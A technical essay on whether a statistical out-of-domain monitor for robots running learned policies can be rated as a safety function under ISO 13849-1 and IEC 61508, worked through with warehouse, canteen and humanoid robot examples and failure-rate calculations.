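# Assuring an out-of-domain monitor as a safety function under machinery standards

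## The monitor, and how machinery standards rate safety functions

An out-of-domain monitor is a component that checks a robot's inputs or internal signals at runtime and reports when conditions fall outside those for which its builders validated the robot. It is used on robots that run a learned policy, a trained model (usually a neural network) that turns sensor data into actions. Machinery engineers rate how far a protective function can be relied on, using either a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1 or a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it. The rating limits how often the function may fail dangerously. Committees wrote these standards with light curtains, interlocked doors and emergency stops in mind, equipment whose correct behaviour an engineer can specify in full. A monitor built statistically from data is different, and it is unsettled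 whether it can carry such a rating.

### Learned policies and their monitors

A conventional industrial robot follows a program, which an engineer can read to find out what the robot will do when, for example, a box is missing. A learned policy has no such program. Developers collect examples, perhaps several thousand recordings of a person steering the arm, and adjust a model's parameters until its outputs resemble the examples. No one specifies the resulting mapping from images to movements, so their confidence in it comes from trials, which cover only the conditions tested. The robot's operational domain is the stated set of places, objects, people, tasks and conditions for which the developers have validated it. Outside that domain, the policy still produces commands, and they may be good, but there is no evidence either way.

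The monitor's calculation can be short. In one common design, a neural network reduces each camera frame to a feature vector *z*, a list of some hundreds of numbers. From frames recorded inside the domain, engineers compute the mean vector *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the features vary together. At runtime the monitor computes

*s* = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is large when a frame lies far from the recorded ones relative to their normal spread. This is the novelty score. When *s* exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the control system reacts, usually by stopping the robot.

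Suppose the engineers set the threshold so that one in-domain frame in a thousand scores above it. At ten frames a second, that would stop a working robot about 36 times an hour, which is far too often. They would either require several high scores in a row, which delays the alarm, or raise the threshold, which lets more unfamiliar scenes through. A missed detection occurs when conditions are outside the domain and the monitor raises no alarm, even though all its equipment is working as designed.

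Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe the same arrangement among the design patterns of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems. When a detection method finds unsafe conditions, it switches the output from the machine-learning component to a simpler back-up. Engineers can design the back-up without AI, and it may be only what the slides call a "fail-safe null action".

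### A robot in a warehouse

One example is a mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a wheeled base, that picks cartons from racks and puts them into bins. Its learned policy uses camera images and joint positions to command the arm and wheels. The operational domain covers the dry, lit aisles of one building, listed carton types up to 15 kg, and trained staff on foot. A monitor scores the camera features as just described and commands a stop when the score stays high.

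The robot also carries a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane a little above the floor. If a person steps into the scanner's protective field, the drives stop. The manufacturer bought the scanner with a certificate, and it works independently of the policy and the monitor. Machinery standards call such devices sensitive protective equipment, meaning equipment that detects persons or parts of persons and signals the control system to reduce the risk to them.

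The scanner does not cover every hazard. For example, somebody might stock an upper shelf with cartons wrapped together in clear film, which the policy's training never included. The policy misidentifies the edge of one carton, and the arm drags the neighbouring carton off the shelf. That carton weighs 15 kg and falls two metres towards a worker. The scanner is working correctly but does not stop the arm, because the worker is standing outside the protective field. Only the monitor could have stopped the arm in time, and only if the film had raised the novelty score above the threshold.

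### From hazard to required level

Machinery safety starts with the whole machine and considers the control system late in the process. The procedure comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard for all machinery. Its 2010 edition is being replaced. ISO's draft, *Safety of machinery* (2024), went to a vote that winter, and *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, invited comments on a further draft until 14 September 2026. The 2024 draft defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

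The designer first determines the limits of the machine: its space, lifetime, operating environment, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the warehouse robot, the designer documents most of the operational domain at this step. Next the designer lists the hazards for every task and every phase of the machine's life, estimates the risk of each, and decides whether it needs reducing. The 2024 draft adds the evolving behaviour of applied AI to what hazard identification should cover.

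Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They start with inherently safe design, such as a lighter arm or a lower speed, then add guards and protective devices, and finally use instructions and warnings for whatever risk remains. After each measure, the designer checks whether it has created a new hazard and, if so, repeats the process. A flowchart of this process, published in 2025 by Pilz, a German maker of safety controls, shows that the control-system standards apply when a protective measure depends on a control system. The laser scanner and the monitor both depend on one, but a bolted fence does not.

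At that point the designer specifies a safety function, which Pilz's glossary defines as a function of the machine whose failure can result in an immediate increase of risk. For example, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell at Siemens for a small two-legged robot. They required the robot to come to a stable standstill when anyone breaks the light curtain on the open side or presses the emergency stop, and not to move again until someone acknowledges a manual reset. This specification includes the trigger, the reaction and the condition for restarting, and a technician can test each of them in an afternoon.

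The designer can then determine the function's required performance level using the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a decision tree with three two-way choices. The designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious (S1 or S2), whether exposure is seldom or frequent (F1 or F2), and whether a person could avoid the harm or would hardly be able to (P1 or P2). The lowest-risk answers lead to PL a and the highest-risk answers to PL e.

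For the scanner's function, a collision with a loaded robot could break bones, which gives S2, and pickers share the aisles all day, which gives F2. Pilz breaks the last judgement, P, into five factors, each graded A, B or C. A single C or three Bs gives P2. Trained staff, room to step aside and a robot that people can see coming might each earn an A, while the robot's medium speed and the complexity of the operations might each earn a B. Two Bs give P1, so the graph gives PL d. If the aisles were so narrow that people could step clear in fewer than half of cases, that would be a third B, and the requirement would rise to PL e. The 2023 edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), acknowledges that any method of risk estimation will vary because its criteria are subjective.

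Designers do not always have this freedom, because standards for a particular kind of machine take precedence over the general ones and often fix the level. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, requires PL d or SIL 2 for most robots. The standard allows PL b or SIL 1 for a lighter class, with a manipulator of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. The paper does not make clear whether the standard covers the warehouse robot, because it lists applications on mobile platforms among the exclusions but elsewhere describes the scope as extending to them. In the United States, a separate series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. The trade association A3 completed it in September 2026 with a part on the duties of users, according to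 Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

Once the required level is known, engineers design the function as a chain of subsystems. Ding and colleagues call theirs detection (a sensor), evaluation (a safety controller) and reaction (whatever stops the machine). The engineers work out the level that the chain achieves and compare it with the required level. Finally, they validate the function by analysis and testing, confirming that it meets its specification and that its hardware, software and protection against systematic failures (those caused by faults in specification, design, software or use) support the claimed level.

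### The levels and the standards behind them

Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when it should. The bands below follow Pilz's chart. The last column converts the upper limit of each band into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | Safety integrity level | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in about |
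|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| PL e | below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |

These are averages over many machines. A fleet of a hundred robots running day and night at the upper limit of PL d would have one dangerous failure of the function in a little over a year. That failure could hurt someone only if a person needed protection before it was found and repaired. Good conventional equipment has far fewer dangerous failures than the limits allow. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection accounts for 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and evaluation for 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Engineers derive such figures mainly from data on how components wear out and break. The PFH is only one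 part of a rating, since a function must also meet requirements on its structure and development.

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is meant both to serve as the basis for sector standards and to apply directly where a sector has none. IEC 62061 is the machinery standard within that framework. It uses SIL 1 to 3, since SIL 4 is not used for machines. Its current text, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), does not cover the design of complex programmable electronics, so developers have to use IEC 61508 for that. ISO 13849-1 grew from an older European standard and uses performance levels (PLs). CEN-CENELEC's *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023) says it applies "regardless of the type of technology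 and energy used", so a hydraulic valve can have a PL just as a computer can. The two machinery standards overlap almost entirely, and DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a notice from the German accident insurers, confirms that designers may use either for a machine's safety controls, including software.

### Demand and safe state

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. For the scanner, a demand occurs whenever a person steps into the robot's path, which may happen many times a shift in a busy aisle. For the monitor, a demand occurs when the robot meets a hazardous out-of-domain condition, such as the cartons in clear film. A new poster at the end of the aisle might raise the novelty score and stop the robot, but the poster endangers no one, so the stop is not a response to a demand. Counting alarms therefore does not give the demand rate, because the count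 includes alarms raised by harmless changes and omits demands that the monitor misses.

The rate matters because the standards treat rare and frequent demands differently. Under IEC 61508, a function that has to act no more than once a year operates in low-demand mode, and its reliability measure is the average probability that it fails when called upon. Above that rate, the measure is the PFH. ISO 13849-1 covers only high-demand and continuous operation and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the rest; the main body of IEC 62061 has the same restriction. Nobody can say in advance whether the warehouse robot will meet a hazardous novelty every week or once in five years. If it is once in five years, the monitor's function would fall outside ISO 13849-1 regardless of how the monitor works.

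A safe state is the condition to which the safety function brings the machine. The definition in IEC 61508-4, quoted by Egawa and Mariani, requires a safety function to "achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. On most machines the safe state is standstill without power. In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power at once; in a category 1 stop, it keeps power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop and then removes it. This scheme suits the warehouse robot fairly well, since its base stands on wheels and brakes can hold both the wheels and the arm. Stopping still carries some risk, because an arm that halts halfway through a pick may be holding a carton over somebody's head.

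Some robots have no safe state that can be reached by cutting the power. If the controller cuts the power of a walking humanoid, the robot falls over, and the fall is itself a hazard. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. Their robot's safe state is balanced standing, which its own control policy has to maintain, and they found no established way to rate that last part of the safety function. The warehouse robot avoids this problem because a brake can stop it after an alarm, so the remaining difficulty is detection.

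### What a rating would have to cover

The function that could be rated is the alarm-and-stop function, which must stop the robot before harm occurs when the robot meets a hazardous condition outside its operational domain. It runs from the camera through the feature network, the score and the threshold to the brakes. The assessment has to cover this whole chain, because the draft of IEC 61508-1 allows the standard to be applied to part of a safety function but does not allow a final SIL statement about that part. A certificate for the scoring software alone would therefore not establish a SIL for the function.

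One difficulty in giving this function a PL or a SIL is that ISO 13849-1 defines a performance level as the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", while the monitor is meant to catch conditions that its designers did not list. An engineer can also decline to claim any rating. Ding and colleagues did so with a second protective stop on their humanoid, which is triggered when an onboard laser sensor detects an obstacle. They kept it running as an extra but left it out of the safety argument because they had established neither its PL nor its independence.

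IEC 61508-1 accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a developer regard the target failure figure as achieved once the function meets all the standard's requirements. A SIL is therefore partly a calculation about hardware and partly a judgement about how carefully people built the function. If the robot's manufacturer printed "PL d" beside the monitor's stop function, the rating would correspond to fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A buyer would need to know whether that figure counts only broken cameras and crashed computers, or also cases where all the equipment worked but the film-wrapped cartons scored just under the threshold.

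## When the monitor is a safety function and when it is not

The same detector, with the same feature network and threshold, may need a rating on one robot but not on another, depending on how much of the machine's risk reduction relies on it. It could play four roles on the warehouse robot alone.

| Role | Example on the warehouse robot | If the monitor silently stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting element of a safety function | Stops the arm when unfamiliar packaging makes a dropped carton likely | A worker near the shelf loses the only protection against that hazard |
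| Diagnostic for another safety channel | Compares camera images with scanner readings and reports a scanner that misses people | Nothing changes until the scanner also fails, and then nobody finds out |
| Limiter | Holds the robot at the aisle entrance when the novelty score is high, so that it meets fewer people | The scanner has to stop the robot more often |
| Aid with no safety credit | Sends the shift supervisor a message that the packaging has changed | Work suffers, but protection stays the same |

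### The silent-failure test

An out-of-domain monitor is part of a safety function if risk would rise immediately when it stopped raising alarms and nobody noticed. This test follows from the definition of a safety function in Pilz's glossary, which is based on an immediate increase in risk. The designer considers one hazard at a time and assumes that the monitor never raises an alarm but every other part of the machine works. If people then have less protection than was assumed in the risk assessment, the monitor is the detecting element of a safety function. If they lose protection only when a second device fails, it is a diagnostic. Risk rises as soon as protection is lost, even if the harm may be years away, because risk includes the probability of harm.

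A limiter is a safety function if the designer relies on it to reach the required accident rate. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states that, in low-demand mode, if a protection system is to face no more than one demand a year, the equipment and its control system may fail dangerously no more than once a year, or roughly 10⁻⁴ times an hour. Suppose that a robot would call on its last safety function ten times a year without the limiter and once a year with it, and that this function fails once in a thousand demands. An accident would then occur about once in 1,000 years with the limiter and once in 100 years without it. The limiter can be left unrated if the designer can accept the 100-year figure, but a designer who needs the 1,000-year figure is relying on the limiter, and its undetected failure raises the risk tenfold.

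The test covers only missing alarms, but a false alarm can also hurt someone because stopping the robot carries its own risks. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports workshop results from the ExamAI project, notes that malfunctions in non-protective functions can also be safety-critical and concludes that it is reasonable to assess every function. A designer who has classed the monitor as an aid therefore still has to check what happens when it stops the robot unnecessarily.

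### What the designer has to show

The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), fits the four roles fairly well. It sorts uses of AI into usage levels by their influence on safety functions, and combines these with a technology class, which indicates how far existing standards can cover the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

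Level A1 applies when AI in a safety-related system can make automated decisions, as a detecting element does. The designer must then show that the whole chain from camera to brakes reaches the required PL or SIL and acts early enough. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes such a chain on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. When the monitor raises an alarm, the control system sets the motion command to zero and the joint brakes lock the arm. Without that stop, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs. If the arm had no other protection, a silent failure of the monitor would expose anyone nearby to such runs.

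A diagnostic falls under level A2. The designer has to show what share of the other channel's dangerous failures the diagnostic finds (its diagnostic coverage), that it finds them soon enough, and that it cannot disturb the channel it checks. An out-of-domain monitor is poorly suited to this role because a high novelty score indicates an unusual scene and gives little information about whether the scanner is broken.

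Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. A limiter is such a technique, and its designer has to show that the remaining safety function is adequate at the demand rate that would occur with the limiter switched off.

Level D, the level for an aid, requires the designer to demonstrate enough segregation that the AI has no effect on the safety function. It is the only level at which the classification table allows learning to continue during operation.

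That choice can be debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, two learned models estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If it does become flammable, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves. The paper assigns level D because the shutdown works independently of the learned models. But the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C. Level D is defensible only if the shutdown would be adequate without any forecast.

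The levels also leave out the size of the risk. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, criticises them for ignoring the risk from the whole system and its application. A monitor guarding against a dropped foam block and one guarding against a dropped engine block would both be at level A1, so the designer still needs the risk graph to find the required PL.

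### The warehouse robot and the hot liquid

On the warehouse robot, whether the monitor is a safety function depends on the hazard. For collisions, it is at most a limiter, because the laser scanner works without it. The scanner cannot prevent a carton from falling, and for that hazard the monitor is the detecting element.

The designer could change the machine instead. A raised lip on the shelf might hold the neighbouring carton back, or a larger protective field might cover everywhere a carton could land. Either change would remove the monitor's safety role for this hazard. The larger field would also cause more stops in a busy aisle, but those are probably easier to accept than the work of rating a learned detector.

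Sometimes no such change is available. For example, a canteen robot might carry open pans of soup between people who have to stand close to be served. Its learned policy was trained with pans of one shape, and the kitchen buys new ones with looser handles. Under the fixed order of risk reduction, the designer would first consider a lid, a smaller pan or cooler soup. If the task rules these out, a scanner does not help because people are supposed to be near the robot, and limiting contact force does not prevent scalds. A monitor that recognises the unfamiliar pan may be the only remaining protection, so the risk increases immediately if it fails silently.

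The required level would be PL e, because a serious burn gives S2, constant exposure gives F2, and a customer with no room to back away gives P2. Pilz's chart allows a reduction of one level when the probability is low, but the designer would need evidence that unfamiliar pans are rare. A stop is not necessarily safe either, because the soup keeps moving if the brakes lock abruptly. The reaction would have to be a slow, level set-down, and that motion would also need a rating.

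### The balancing humanoid

With a humanoid, the designer would have no rating even if the detector were perfect. Ding and colleagues used a Unitree G1 EDU to carry one-inch cubes between two stations beside a conveyor. They built everything outside the robot from conventional certified parts, so that any part they could not rate had to be inside it. The light curtain and the emergency-stop button feed a fail-safe controller, which sends the stop command over a wireless link. The link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost or corrupted safety messages. If no messages arrive, a watchdog timer triggers a stop.

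The paper compares this chain with the Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. In the reference design, two contactors (heavy switches) cut the power. They contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of the total 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is well within PL e. On the humanoid, a software controller on the robot's ordinary onboard computer and the policy that keeps the robot balanced take the place of the contactors. Neither has a PFH. The paper therefore claims no PL for the complete system and warns that the reference figures do not describe the humanoid's hardware.

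The light curtain responds in 11 ms, the input module in 4–10 ms and the safety controller in 15–40 ms. The wireless link takes 30–39 ms, and the robot takes another 5–20 ms to receive the command. The robot then takes 0.3–1.0 s to stop, longer than all the other steps combined. The reported worst case is about 1.1 s, based on the measured wireless delay. With the full 192 ms that the watchdog allows, it would be nearly 1.3 s.

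The response time determines how far the light curtain must stand from the hazard. ISO 13855 gives the distance as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is the speed of an approaching person, *T* the total stopping time and *C* an allowance for how far someone can reach through before the curtain reacts. With 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 1.1 s, the first term alone is 1.76 m, more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain in the meantime. Ding and colleagues treat the distance only as a bound, because most of *T* comes from the part they cannot rate.

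Lost communication was tested by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired uplink and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5–1.3 s and did not fall. Twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a failure rate of one in five. Nuisance stops, availability and stopping distance at different speeds were left to a later study.

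A harder stop is not always safer on such a robot. An abrupt halt can disturb it more than the balance controller can correct, and if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before stopping. The balancing policy may also fail during or after the stop. Ding and colleagues discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced halt and triggers the stop while it can. They conclude that the monitor may reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable PFH.

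Suppose the humanoid also had an out-of-domain monitor to stop it on a wet floor that its developers never tested. If the monitor failed silently, the robot would walk on and might fall onto somebody, so the monitor would be a detecting element. But it could not complete a rated safety function, because the balanced stop that follows the alarm has no rating, and a false alarm might cause a fall. Until someone can rate that stop, the designer has to rely on physical measures, such as keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall.

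### Moving the requirement from the policy to the monitor

If the monitor is part of the safety function, the policy might not need its own rating. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that a learned component cannot directly meet the functional safety standards. They reason that conventional software behaves as designed, so a sound development process is evidence that it will behave correctly, whereas a learned component can produce wrong outputs even after a faultless process.

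One proposal is to add a separate monitor that checks a learned component's output or the actuator feedback, and stops the software or substitutes a safe value when it detects danger. Engineers first analyse whether a common cause could disable both the monitor and the component, or whether a failure in one could spread to the other, and remove the causes they find. If the two are sufficiently independent, the engineers may treat the learned component as non-safety-related and develop the monitor to the SIL originally assigned to that component. On the warehouse robot, a SIL 2 requirement on the policy would apply to the monitor's chain instead, and the developers could build the policy under ordinary quality management.

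This is useful to anyone who retrains a policy often, because Morikawa and Matsubara estimate that engineers need only repeat the integration test after retraining. They scored five approaches from 0 to 3 on each of four kinds of cost and difficulty, where lower is better. The monitor scored 7 in total, against 11 for three or more redundant learned components. Aviation engineers already divide requirements in a similar way. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) gives the example of a monitor and back-up developed to assurance level A, the most demanding, while the complex function they protect needs only level C.

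An out-of-domain monitor is usually learned, like the policy it monitors. Morikawa and Matsubara gave the monitor a low difficulty score because they rated it like a conventional system. But a novelty detector fitted to data can be wrong even if its development process was faultless, so their reason for denying the policy a SIL applies equally to the monitor. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), a study at five companies, complained that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor instead, and it shouldn't be". The study recommends dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could make the monitor faster and less restrictive but might also impose requirements on the training data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a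 white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, describes the reliability of out-of-distribution monitors as "not guaranteed".

The monitor has a narrower task than the policy because it only decides whether to stop, and engineers can set it to err on the side of stopping. They can also leave it unchanged while they retrain the policy, although they must then check that it still fits the new one. These properties make the monitor a smaller and more stable thing to assess than the policy, but they do not establish a SIL.

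The argument works best for a conventional monitor. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor for robots that work with people, with machine-checked proofs that every action it selects complies with its safety policy and is the least restrictive one permitted. Such proofs establish how the monitor responds to its inputs, but not whether its designers thought of cartons wrapped in film. Engineers can therefore move the requirement to a conventional monitor for hazards that a rule can describe. The objection holds for the unfamiliar conditions that remain, which are the reason for having an out-of-domain monitor.

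The scheme also depends on a safe state that the machine can reach without the policy. Brakes provide one for the warehouse robot. The humanoid needs its balancing policy to stand still, so a monitor cannot make that policy non-safety-related.

### Three architectures

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component. Designers can use them alone or together, and the out-of-domain monitor has a different role in each.

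The back-up architecture, which the warehouse robot already uses, consists of a detector, a switch and a simpler non-AI back-up. An out-of-domain monitor is a detector in this architecture. The detector may check the policy's inputs, its outputs or internal signals such as neuron activations. According to the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when the inputs have many dimensions, and a classifier can be both confident and wrong. The text allows the detector to use AI if the developer considers how independent it is of the policy. On a moving machine, the switch must also happen while the back-up can still reach a safe state. The canteen robot, for example, would need its alarm before the pan began to slip, because a set-down routine cannot recover soup that is already spilling.

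In the supervision architecture, a non-AI function limits what the policy may command. Fixed limits on commands are not enough for a machine with inertia, so engineers can use a barrier function, which marks out the states from which the machine can still avoid danger. For an arm that approaches a boundary at speed *v*, at distance *d*, with a braking deceleration *a*, a simple version is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

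The supervisor lets the policy continue while *h* is positive and brakes when *h* reaches zero. At 1 m/s, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², it must start braking 25 cm before the boundary. This works whether or not the scene is familiar, so if the supervisor covers the hazard, the out-of-domain monitor is only a limiter or an aid. However, tight limits can cancel the benefit of a learned policy, and some hazards can occur within them. For example, the arm that drags the neighbouring carton off the shelf may be within its permitted speed and space.

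In the redundancy architecture, several learned components process the same situation and a voter combines their outputs. If two components disagree, the system can stop, and adding a third lets it outvote one and continue. In their 2022 slides on the draft, Egawa and Mariani reserved redundancy for cases where engineers know neither safe limits nor a back-up. TR 5469 recommends diversity between the components, for example through different teams, training data and sensors. Disagreement can then indicate unfamiliar conditions, which makes the comparison an out-of-domain monitor. But Delseny and colleagues point out that independence between redundant learned components is difficult to demonstrate. If three policies are trained on recordings from the same warehouse, and no recording includes film-wrapped cartons, all three might misjudge the same edge, and the voter would pass their unanimous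 command to the arm.

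## Equipment failures, design faults and missed detections

Engineers calculate the PFH used to rate the warehouse robot's monitor by estimating how often the camera, the computer and the stop circuit break down. The calculation excludes hazards that the monitor misses while all three are working.

### Three reasons for a missing alarm

Suppose the arm reaches for a film-wrapped carton and the monitor raises no alarm. The cause could be a random hardware failure, such as a burnt-out image sensor in the camera. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will burn out, but failure data give a rate for sensors of that type.

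A programmer might also type the threshold with an extra zero. Every robot with that software would then miss most unfamiliar scenes from its first day of operation, which is a systematic failure. Engineers can remove the cause of such a failure only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures, according to *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide to ISO 13849-1 from the German accident insurers' research institute. The guide's examples include faulty development tools and use in the wrong environment.

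The monitor can also miss a detection when nothing is wrong with it. The camera works, the software matches its specification and the threshold is the one the designers chose, but the feature network's output for film-wrapped cartons is so similar to its output for ordinary ones that the score stays just below the threshold. In ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), this is a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on what a correctly built function can do. The standard covers driver assistance and automated driving, where a camera or radar can misread a scene even though every part works.

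| Kind of failure | Example | Usual remedy | In the calculated PFH? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | The image sensor burns out | Better parts, a second channel, self-tests | Yes |
| Systematic failure | The threshold has an extra zero | Reviews, testing, correction of the error | No |
| Performance insufficiency | Film-wrapped cartons score just under the threshold | More data, another sensor, a narrower operational domain | No |

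### Calculating the PFH

The calculation in ISO 13849-1 starts with the category, which describes the structure of the circuit. Categories B and 1 have a single channel (a chain of parts that can carry out the function by itself) and nothing that tests it. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel at intervals. Categories 3 and 4 usually have two channels, so that one broken part cannot disable the function.

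In its simplest form, the monitor has one channel consisting of the camera, the computer and the stop circuit. The designer needs a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) for each part. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 300 years for the camera, 200 for the computer and 600 for the stop circuit. The camera's figure means that among 300 cameras in normal service, about one a year fails dangerously, not that a camera lasts 300 years.

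The channel fails when any of its parts fails, so the failure rates add up:

1/300 + 1/200 + 1/600 = 1/100 per year.

The channel's MTTF_D is therefore 100 years, and its PFH is 1/(100 × 8,760 h), or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is within the range for PL c, but the monitor cannot be rated at that level. As Hauke and colleagues explain, an untested channel reaches PL c only in category 1, which requires well-tried components and excludes microprocessors. The monitor's channel contains a computer, so the monitor belongs to category B, which allows at most PL b. Better parts would not raise the monitor's level. According to ISO's 2026 technical report on the PFH calculation, ISO 13849-1 caps each channel's MTTF_D at 100 years in categories B to 3 so that designers cannot reach the higher levels without redundancy or testing.

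The figure for the stop circuit also depends on false alarms, because the contactors that cut the power wear out with use. Their manufacturer states a B10_D value, the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. For *n* operations a year,

MTTF_D = 10 × B10_D / *n*.

A component with a B10_D of one million cycles and about 16,700 stops a year has an MTTF_D of 600 years. If a badly set threshold stopped the robot 36 times an hour around the clock, the component's MTTF_D would fall to about 32 years, and that of the whole channel would fall from 100 years to 25.

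To reach PL d, the designer can add a second camera, computer and stop circuit, with self-tests in both channels. The measure of these tests is diagnostic coverage (DC), which Pilz defines as the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = *λ*_DD / *λ*_D.

In Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024), coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high. For a whole channel, the designer weights the coverage of each part by its share of the failure rate. In the example, the camera accounts for a third of the dangerous failures, the computer for half and the stop circuit for a sixth. If the tests find 60%, 90% and 99% of these failures respectively, the channel's coverage is

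0.60/3 + 0.90/2 + 0.99/6 = 81.5%,

which is low. If the designer raises the camera's coverage to 90%, perhaps by having each computer compare both images, the result is 91.5%, which is medium.

Diagnostic coverage measures how well the self-tests detect broken parts, not the share of unfamiliar scenes that the monitor detects. A monitor with 99% diagnostic coverage could still miss half of all film-wrapped cartons, because it can miss them when no part is broken.

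Two channels can also fail together, for example through a voltage surge or dust on both lenses. Under ISO 13849-1, measures against such common-cause failures earn points. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (Bauder, Bömer and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the German electrical industry association, gives the required minimum as 65 points. The standard's PFH table is then based on the assumptions that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels and that the machine is in use for 20 years.

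Designers normally look up the result in that table. With the same assumptions, an approximate formula for two identical channels is

PFH ≈ *βλ* + (1 − DC) *λ*²*T*,

where *λ* is the dangerous failure rate of one channel, *β* the common-cause share and *T* the period of use. The term *βλ* covers failures that disable both channels at once. The rest covers an undetected failure in one channel followed by a failure in the other. Averaged over the period of use, the probability that a given channel has already failed unnoticed is about (1 − DC)*λT*/2, and the factor of ½ disappears because either channel may fail first. For an MTTF_D of 100 years and 20 years of use, *λT* is 0.2.

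| Circuit | Approximate calculation | PFH (per hour) | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untested channel, category B | *λ* | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL b, because of the structure |
| Two channels, DC of 60%, category 3 | (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) *λ* | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, DC of 90%, category 3 | (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) *λ* | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |

Ding and colleagues used a cautious common-cause share of 10% when they cross-checked their figures under IEC 62061. With that share, the PFH in the last row would triple to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the band for PL d.

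Category 2 would need less equipment and can also reach PL d. According to Hauke and colleagues, the tests must normally run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, unless they run at the moment of demand and bring the machine to a safe state in time. If the robot met one hazardous novelty per eight-hour shift, the monitor would need a test at least every 4.8 minutes. The equipment that evaluates the test must be separate from the channel, which rules out a self-test that runs only as software on the monitor's own computer. Two copies of the scoring program on one computer do not normally count as two channels, because both stop when the computer breaks.

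None of these steps accounts for what the feature network can recognise. If a software error kept the novelty score at zero, the monitor would never raise an alarm, but its calculated PFH would not increase.

### The missed-detection rate

The rate at which misses lead to danger is the product of three quantities:

*λ*_miss = *r* × *m* × *d*,

where *r* is the number of hazardous novel events per hour, *m* the probability that the monitor misses one, and *d* the probability that a miss leads to danger. Some misses do not, because the policy may happen to handle the unfamiliar carton correctly.

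Suppose that there is one such event per eight-hour shift, that the monitor misses 5% of them and that every miss is dangerous. The rate is then

0.125 × 0.05 × 1 = 6.25 × 10⁻³ per hour,

or one dangerous miss every 20 shifts. This is 6,250 times the upper limit for PL d, and about 137,000 times the hardware figure for the better two-channel circuit.

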